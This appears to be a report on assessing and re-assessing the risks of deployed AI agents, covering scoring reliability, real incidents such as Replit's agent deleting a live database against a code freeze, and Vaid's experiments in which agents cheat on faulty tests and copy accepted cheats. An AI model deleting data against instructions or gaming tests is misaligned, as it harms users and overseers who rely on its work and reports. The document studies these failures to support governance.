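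*On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (eight2late, 2009) notes that models which add up a few factors can outperform unaided judgement, but only when somebody has checked their predictions against real outcomes. Cox found little rigorous research on whether risk matrices improve decisions. Such research is also lacking for the GovTech framework and the TrustX classification.

A common scale makes people consider the same questions about every agent and can separate serious risks from trivial ones, but it is much less useful for close decisions. A firm could keep the scale and write the assumed loss and its yearly probability beside each score, which would expose most of the errors in the table above.

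### Do assessors agree?

The longest record comes from software security, where analysts rate flaws with CVSS, the industry's standard scoring system. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users. The users disagreed about common types of flaw, including on basic points such as how an attacker would reach the flaw and whether a user had to do something first. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% of this smaller group changed a severity rating.

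Wunder and colleagues found that unclear parts of CVSS contributed more to inconsistent scores than assessors' lack of experience or unfamiliarity with the documentation, which 30% of participants had never read. About 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

Organisations also disagree about scores. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the scores in the US National Vulnerability Database with those from 266 bodies that publish their own. For 73% of these bodies, the answers for the median flaw differed from the database's on at least one of the eight CVSS questions. Microsoft once rated one flaw critical and another medium, although their descriptions were identical. Some differences were justified, and consistency has improved since 2025.

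Switching to another scoring system can change priorities even more. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found no agreement beyond chance between CVSS and EPSS, a system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. Some disagreement is expected, because CVSS measures severity and EPSS measures likelihood. Still, a firm cannot expect two scoring systems to produce the same priority list, or two methods of tiering agents to produce the same tiers.

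Assessors of AI risks have sometimes agreed well. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Eight people from universities and industry used OWASP's scoring system for flaws in agents to rate 25 threats to a payment system for AI agents. Any two raters put a threat in the same severity band 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.80. With so few threats, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.98.

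The raters practised on two examples first, and the questionnaire described how each system was set up. They answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and a formula turned their answers into a band. An assessor using GovTech's scales has to choose the impact and likelihood directly, which leaves more room for disagreement.

Two assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time, and their scores were within one level of each other 97% of the time. They mostly differed when documents described a control but the assessors could find no direct evidence of it.

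A one-level difference between two assessors' scores can decide whether a risk needs controls. If the assessors matched on 60% of impact scores and, independently, on 60% of likelihood scores, they would agree on both for 36% of risks. A firm could reduce the problem by having a second person score any risk that is one point from the threshold.

More guidance won't settle every disagreement between raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. Their agreement was poor on every factor and worst on the items with the highest stakes. The experts applied different principles about what an AI system should do in such cases, so an average of their scores might reflect nobody's view. Someone with authority has to choose which principle to apply before the scores can mean much.

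Practitioners also struggle when the categories come from law. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a large company classify AI systems under the EU's AI Act. In the main trial, 21 of 67 participants reported difficulty with particular questions. Terms such as "safety component" confused people, while definitions, examples and a clear description of the system's purpose helped. The study did not test whether two people would classify the same system the same way.

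Firms that keep each assessor's scores can measure, at little cost, how closely the assessors agree. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel rated agent platforms from 1 to 10, but the researchers kept only the combined scores, so they could not calculate how closely the panel members agreed.

### Language models as assessors

A language model can score hundreds of risks quickly, but its scores may be consistently too low or too high. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) gave 18 descriptions of a company's security practices to 50 technology and security professionals and five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each person and model rated the risk from 0 to 10.

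The professionals' scores averaged 3.60 and the models' averaged 1.94. The two groups ranked the descriptions similarly, with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. But if a firm treated every risk with an average score of at least 3, it would treat 17 of the 18 risks using the professionals' scores and only 3 using the models' scores.

The professionals may have been wrong. Nobody knew the true level of risk, and their scores had a standard deviation of 2.44, so two professionals could easily differ by 2 or 3 points. Senior staff gave higher scores than junior staff, perhaps because they saw more dangers or were more cautious. Newer models may score differently from the five in the study.

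Models seem to agree most when the criteria are explicit. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), language models judged medical answers for several kinds of risk. Their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.53 to 0.71 for risks identifiable from particular wording, such as how an answer expresses a dosage. It was lower for risks that require clinical judgement, at 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medicines.

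Missing facts cause errors too. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested models that assign CVSS scores to reports of security flaws. Reading a single CVSS question differently moved a score by up to 1.4 points, enough to change the severity level. In one case, the report did not explain what could trigger the flaw, and some models scored it on the opposite assumption from the human reviewers. A tool would be more useful if it requested the missing fact instead of filling it in with a guess.

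### ARCvisor and its pilot

GovTech's ARCvisor uses language models to help with the whole assessment. The user fills in a form or links to the agent's code. If the user links to code, one model reads the most relevant files and writes a description of the system. Another model suggests a list of the agent's capabilities, which the user corrects.

The tool then uses fixed rules to look up the corresponding risks in GovTech's register, so the same capabilities always produce the same risks. It uses a stronger model to generate explanations of how each risk could arise in this agent and proposed impact and likelihood scores, with reasons. After the user edits the scores and sets the thresholds, the tool lists controls from the register. The user records which controls are in place or planned and describes the residual risk.

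*ARCvisor* reports a small internal pilot in which governance and engineering staff assessed real agents that GovTech was considering for use. They rated the tool an average of 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy. All of them said it took less than half the time of a manual assessment.

The time saving matters because an assessment that takes too long may never happen. The accuracy figure is weaker evidence because it is based on whether users thought the results were correct. They had seen the model's scores and reasons first, which may have influenced their judgement. The pilot also didn't measure whether two assessors using the tool would reach the same scores.

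One participant found that ARCvisor had missed one of the system's capabilities. This kind of error can do more harm than a score that is one point too low, because the assessment then omits every risk linked to that capability. If ARCvisor missed file and data management, for example, the assessment would lose four entries.

A better trial would have two people score the same agent separately before seeing the model's suggestions, and again afterwards. If their scores moved closer together, the suggestions would have made the scoring more consistent, though both people might have moved towards the same mistake.

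### Three failures and their likely scores

The scores can also be checked against real failures. Those in this table are estimates of what a reasonable assessor would have given on GovTech's scales before each failure.

| Event | Impact | Likelihood | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive | Product above 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a company database, July 2025 | 4 | 3 | Treat | Treat | Treat | Treat |
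| An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol deletes users' files, 2026 | 3 | 4 | Treat | Treat | No | Treat |
| Thieves hijack an AI tool at Binance, October 2026 | 5 | 2 | Treat | No | Treat | Treat |

The software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his company's live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. He later recovered the data. GovTech's register lists this risk under file and data management, as the deletion of files or database tables. Losing a live database could easily cost more than $100,000, which gives an impact of 4. A likelihood of 3 seems fair for mid-2025, when there were fewer known cases.

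The missing control was a technical block on changes to the live database, or at least a required approval for destructive ones. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent was able to ignore it. Replit's chief executive later announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Liu and colleagues expect any coding assistant connected to live systems to be in their high tier, so strict controls would also have been required under the TrustX classification.

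*The model may not be your biggest risk* (Lorica, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files unprompted, weeks after the company had flagged the risk. The same register entry applies. Several cases were known by 2026, so the likelihood should have been 4. The impact would be 3 for a business with important documents and poor backups, but 2 for someone with little to lose, in which case none of the four rules would require controls.

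The missing controls were probably approval before any deletion and a limit on which folders the agent could change. Lorica recommends separating permission to read from permission to write and enforcing such limits outside the model. TrustX's reversibility dimension covers this failure, but the score would depend on whether the user had backups.

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange **Binance**. Futurism reported in November 2026 that, according to Binance's investigation, their months of preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element.

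The closest register entry is excessive permissions, a baseline risk, with external manipulation as the failure mode. If the tool could move funds itself, the entries for business transactions would apply too. An assessor could easily have scored the impact at 5. A likelihood of 2 fits an attack that needs unusual skill or inside knowledge, although an exchange that expects state-backed thieves could justify a 3.

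The moderate rule would have left the risk untreated at a likelihood of 2, and the rule that multiplies the scores would have done the same at a likelihood of 1. The missing control was probably a tighter limit on what the tool could reach, though this is inferred from the tool's role in the theft. Access to the exchange's most valuable data would have been enough for the high tier on the TrustX rubric.

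The theft also shows that GovTech's top impact score covers too wide a range of losses. The top band starts at $1 million, and the loss was 6,300 times that. An exchange would need several more bands to distinguish a costly error from one that threatened the whole business.

### The problem of hindsight

These comparisons may overstate how well the methods work. An assessor who knows that a database was deleted can easily give the deletion a high score and name the control that would have stopped it. Before the event, the same assessor would have had dozens of other risks to consider.

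The methods also draw on past failures. Khoo and colleagues used the Replit case to help justify their likelihood score for deletions, so the case cannot also show whether that score was right. Liu and colleagues likewise based their list of coding risks on published incidents.

Looking only at failures hides false alarms. A method that rated every agent as high risk would have caught all three events, but its ratings wouldn't help anyone decide where to look first. The TrustX rule comes close to this because it puts nearly every combination of scores in the high tier. A fair comparison would include agents that received high scores and ran for years without trouble.

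A single failure doesn't prove that a low likelihood score was wrong. If 1,000 firms each run an agent with a 1% yearly chance of a serious failure, about ten of them should have one every year, and the news will cover those ten.

### What a worked example can test

A worked example can show whether a method is clear. If a reader cannot get from the agent's description to the published result, the instructions or the example must contain a mistake. TrustX's payment example fails this check because it contradicts TrustX's own rubric.

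Examples can also show whether a method separates agents that should be treated differently. Khoo and colleagues' method does this for Vibe Coder and Researcher. But a method's designers usually choose the examples, and they can pick agents that it separates well. The evidence would be more convincing if outsiders chose the agents and scored them without seeing the expected answers.

Worked examples can't show that the scores are accurate, because they use hypothetical agents, which have no real outcomes to compare with the scores. The pilots GovTech recommends use real systems, but they mainly test whether the thresholds and controls are practical. To test accuracy, a firm has to record its scores and define what counts as a failure before deployment, then compare the scores with the failures that occur.

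A firm can check its likelihood scores for common failures fairly quickly. Suppose it runs 20 similar agents for a year. If a risk has a 10% yearly chance of occurring in each agent, the firm should expect about two failures, and if the chance is 50%, about ten. From the count, it could tell whether its assessors had confused a likelihood of 3 with a 4.

Rare failures are much harder to check. With a 1% yearly chance, the firm would have an 82% chance of seeing no failures. If the true chance were 5%, it would still see none 36% of the time. A year without failures would therefore do little to show which figure was right, and the firm would need records from many other organisations to find out.

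## When does an assessment stop being valid?

Checking scores against a year of failures only works if the agent stays the same all year, and many agents don't. The provider can update the underlying model on its own schedule. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that an agent a firm fully tested yesterday may run on a different model today, even though nobody at the firm changed anything. Staff may also edit the agent's instructions without telling the people who approved the agent. The documents it searches and the other agents whose output it uses also change.

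New tools and wider permissions are easier to notice because someone at the firm has to grant them. Changes in how people supervise an agent are the hardest to track because they don't alter its settings. For example, a clerk who used to read every invoice may start clicking "approve" after two seconds.

Liu and colleagues tell users of the TrustX classification to reassess an agent after any change in its capabilities, tools or deployment context. They don't mention switching the agent to a new model. An assessor could count this as a change in capabilities, but the rubric doesn't measure model ability, so the scores would probably stay the same.

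### A new model in the same coding agent

Suppose the company behind Vibe Coder, the hypothetical agent that builds web apps, moves it to a much stronger model and keeps the same tools, folders, credentials and staging environment. The agent's list of action capabilities is therefore the same, but the company should reopen at least five scores. The scores below are invented, except for the original deletion score, which comes from Khoo and colleagues.

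| Risk | Old impact, likelihood | New impact, likelihood | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is too weak for the job | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | It completes more tasks correctly |
| The agent deletes files or tables by mistake | 3, 4 | 3, 3 | It makes fewer mistakes, and staging still limits the damage |
| The agent's code has a security flaw | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | Each script is safer, but there are many more scripts |
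| A malicious web page takes control of the agent | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | It resists more attacks, but a hijacked agent might find a way out of staging |
| The model pursues a goal its developer did not intend | 3, 2 | 4, 2 | It could do more damage and hide it better |

The number of security flaws rises because the new model writes more scripts. If the old model wrote 20 scripts a week and 10% had a flaw, the company got two flawed scripts. If the new model writes 200 a week and only 3% have a flaw, the company gets six, and the reviewer has ten times as many scripts to check.

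Under GovTech's moderate rule, which treats risks that score at least 3 for both impact and likelihood, the upgrade only removes the first risk from the list, so the company would see it as a pure improvement. The conservative rule would add the risk of an unintended goal, and the aggressive rule would add the malicious web page. A team that multiplies the two scores would get 12 for the web page both before and after the upgrade, even though the worst outcome is now more serious.

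These directions are reasonable starting guesses, and the company should test them. A newer model isn't always safer in a given setting. VentureBeat's figures for attacks on coding agents were worse for Claude Opus 4.8 than for the earlier Opus 4.6, though the tests may have differed. Before switching, the company could run both models on the same tasks and attacks, and check whether the reviewer still catches faults the team planted in the code.

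### How quickly models improve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures an AI agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

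METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year (2 to the power of 12 ÷ 3.6). A company that reviews its agents every January and always uses the newest model would end the year with a model whose horizon is about ten times that of the model it assessed. Horizons would grow about 3.2-fold between reviews held every six months, and about 1.8-fold between reviews held every three months.

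Capability can jump when a single model is replaced. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 5 hours and that of its successor, released two and a half months later, at about 12. However, the successor's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the gain could have been anything from very small to more than tenfold.

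The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. If a doubling time of 3.6 months is also within 10% of the truth, horizons grow between 8-fold and 13-fold a year.

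A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't mean ten times the ability or risk. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is also far too low for most unsupervised work, and as an average it hides large differences between tasks of similar length. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

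METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and require little background knowledge, while most office work is messier. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

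Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between tests and real work is very large. Using internal figures from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), Naam calculates that at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam got those estimates by converting scores on another index of ability into METR's units, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts.

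A firm whose agent handles customer complaints has little reason to assume that its model becomes ten times as capable each year. That trend applies much better to coding agents and to attackers, who also use AI to write software. Even for coding agents, the date of the last review matters less than whether the model has changed since. An agent on the same model version doesn't become more capable over time, although its attackers may get better tools. A yearly review is too infrequent if the firm replaces the model in February and doesn't reassess the agent until the following January.

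### How much autonomy people give their agents

People also give an agent more freedom as they get used to it, as the rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users showed. Anthropic found that human interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they may have had good reason to intervene less.

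The median stretch of uninterrupted work by agents stayed at about 45 seconds, according to the website jc-aiwiki's notes on Anthropic's study. These measurements end in January 2026, several generations of models ago, and people may give agents considerably more freedom now.

This drift matters for an assessment that relies on human approval, even if the software never changes. Suppose a person who reviews each step catches 80% of harmful actions, and nobody catches any in a fully automatic session. If 20% of sessions are automatic, roughly the share for new Claude Code users, 36% of harmful actions get through. If 40% are automatic, as for experienced users, 52% get through. Some experienced users may watch closely and interrupt when something looks wrong, or use automatic approval only for safe tasks, which would make the increase smaller. The firm can find out whether this is the case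 only by looking at what its own staff do.

### Agents that behave well alone

Testing each agent separately can miss problems that arise when agents work together. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj describe agents that each pass their own tests but together produce an outcome nobody intended, because no test covered how the others would behave.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments (with the design and predictions fixed in advance) on 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task properly. An agent cheated if its code produced the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

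When Vaid tested agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of their teammates' submissions, where code that passed the visible tests was labeled "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the opening round, when the file was still empty and team members had no example of cheating to copy, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions: code that passes the visible tests counts as accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

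The 94% figure comes from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and rates for other models varied widely. In a later experiment, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated without an accepted cheat in the file, and 86% did so once Vaid had put one there. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the same change raised the rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a firm should not assume that Claude models are immune, because Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

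Catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. When an AI reviewer checked submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the file had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the file had already marked it as accepted.

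Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how much cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

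Every task in these experiments was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The experiments show that cheating can spread quickly under the right conditions, but not how often those conditions arise at work. The technology site tbreak reports a similar case from Google DeepMind, in which agents sharing a library of proofs found a flaw in the automatic grader. One agent's trick helped the group clear its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, but they had no way to stop it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that in real incidents, the agents that joined in may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

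### Does a group inherit its riskiest member's tier?

Liu and colleagues assign a group of agents the risk tier of its riskiest member because a high-risk agent can easily pass its effects on to a low-risk one. The rule works when the danger starts with one risky member, such as an agent that can make payments and takes instructions from a harmless-looking assistant.

All the agents in Vaid's teams ran on the same model with the same tools and instructions, and each was fairly reliable alone. If every agent in a team of 16 belongs in the medium tier, the rule puts the team in the medium tier too.

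If separate assessments give each of the 16 agents a 7% chance of cheating, a firm would expect about one to cheat. If the agents acted independently, there would be a 69% chance that at least one would cheat. But if an automatic check accepts one agent's cheat and the other 15 agents see it, about 14 of them will copy it at Vaid's 94% rate, bringing the total to about 15 bad submissions.

The TrustX rubric does not clearly require an assessor to raise an agent's scores when it joins a team. Its dimension for control over other agents covers supervising them, not working alongside them, and its checklist item on coordination between agents does not affect the tier. A careful assessor might still raise a few scores. For example, they could count the shared file as long-term memory, which would score 3 for persistence and put the team in the high tier.

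A firm should therefore assess the group as a system in its own right, including anything the agents share. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during evaluations, and suggests labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests and giving honest agents a way to reverse a mistaken acceptance. In one experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Starting a new conversation for each job may also help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

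### Keeping an assessment up to date

Firms have four main ways to stop an assessment from going out of date, and each suits different changes.

| Remedy | What it catches best | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassessment triggers | New models, tools and instructions | Repeated testing | Misses changes that nobody listed |
| Permissions that expire | Access that the agent no longer needs | Staff time, and interruptions when a renewal is late | Staff may renew without looking |
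| Continuous monitoring | Changes in how agents and supervisors behave | Logging and false alarms | May notice only after the harm |
| Updated registers | New kinds of failure | Scoring the new risk for every affected agent | Waits until somebody has documented the failure |

Setting up a trigger for reassessment is cheap, but the reassessment itself is expensive. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj propose software that regularly checks with the provider which version of the model is running and scans the agent's configuration after every edit. They require at least 500 sample runs to approve an agent in their top tier, so a bank with 20 such agents would need 10,000 runs for each new model, or 48,000 a year if a new model arrived every two and a half months. The bank could save money by testing each new model once for the risks all the agents share, then testing each agent only for the risks specific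 to its job.

Tests also go out of date as models improve. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars. An ordinary firm can leave that work to METR and the developers and spend its own budget on tasks and attacks specific to its agents.

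Access usually continues until someone revokes it, but a permission with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. Suppose a firm has 100 agents with five permissions each, and every permission lasts three months. Staff would have to make 2,000 renewals a year, which would take about 333 hours at ten minutes each, and they would approve many without checking them. If only each agent's most dangerous permission expired, such as making payments, there would be 400 renewals and about 67 hours of work, and the person signing could look at recent logs each time. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a stricter rule, under which an agent cannot run at all without a current validation. That protects a trading desk from an untested agent, but a late test could also stop payroll.

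Continuous monitoring is the only one of the four that would detect the clerk who approves invoices in two seconds. It can also compare an agent's written reasoning with samples from the time of its approval, but this comparison can raise too many false alarms. In Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, a common way of calibrating it flagged about 90% of top-tier agents whose reasoning had not changed. Their own calibration removed this problem. Organizations also need a quick way to act on what monitoring reveals, since Vaid's agents copied cheats that a reviewer had already rejected. Vaid leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared file would stop the copying.

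Updating the register shares what one team has learned with all the others. GovTech's register already has an entry for agents that reinforce one another's mistakes, and a governance team could add one for agents that copy a teammate's cheat after it has been accepted. If scoring the new entry took 15 minutes per agent and the firm had 200 agents that share their work, scoring them all would take 50 hours. The team could begin with the agents whose work no person reviews before software accepts it.
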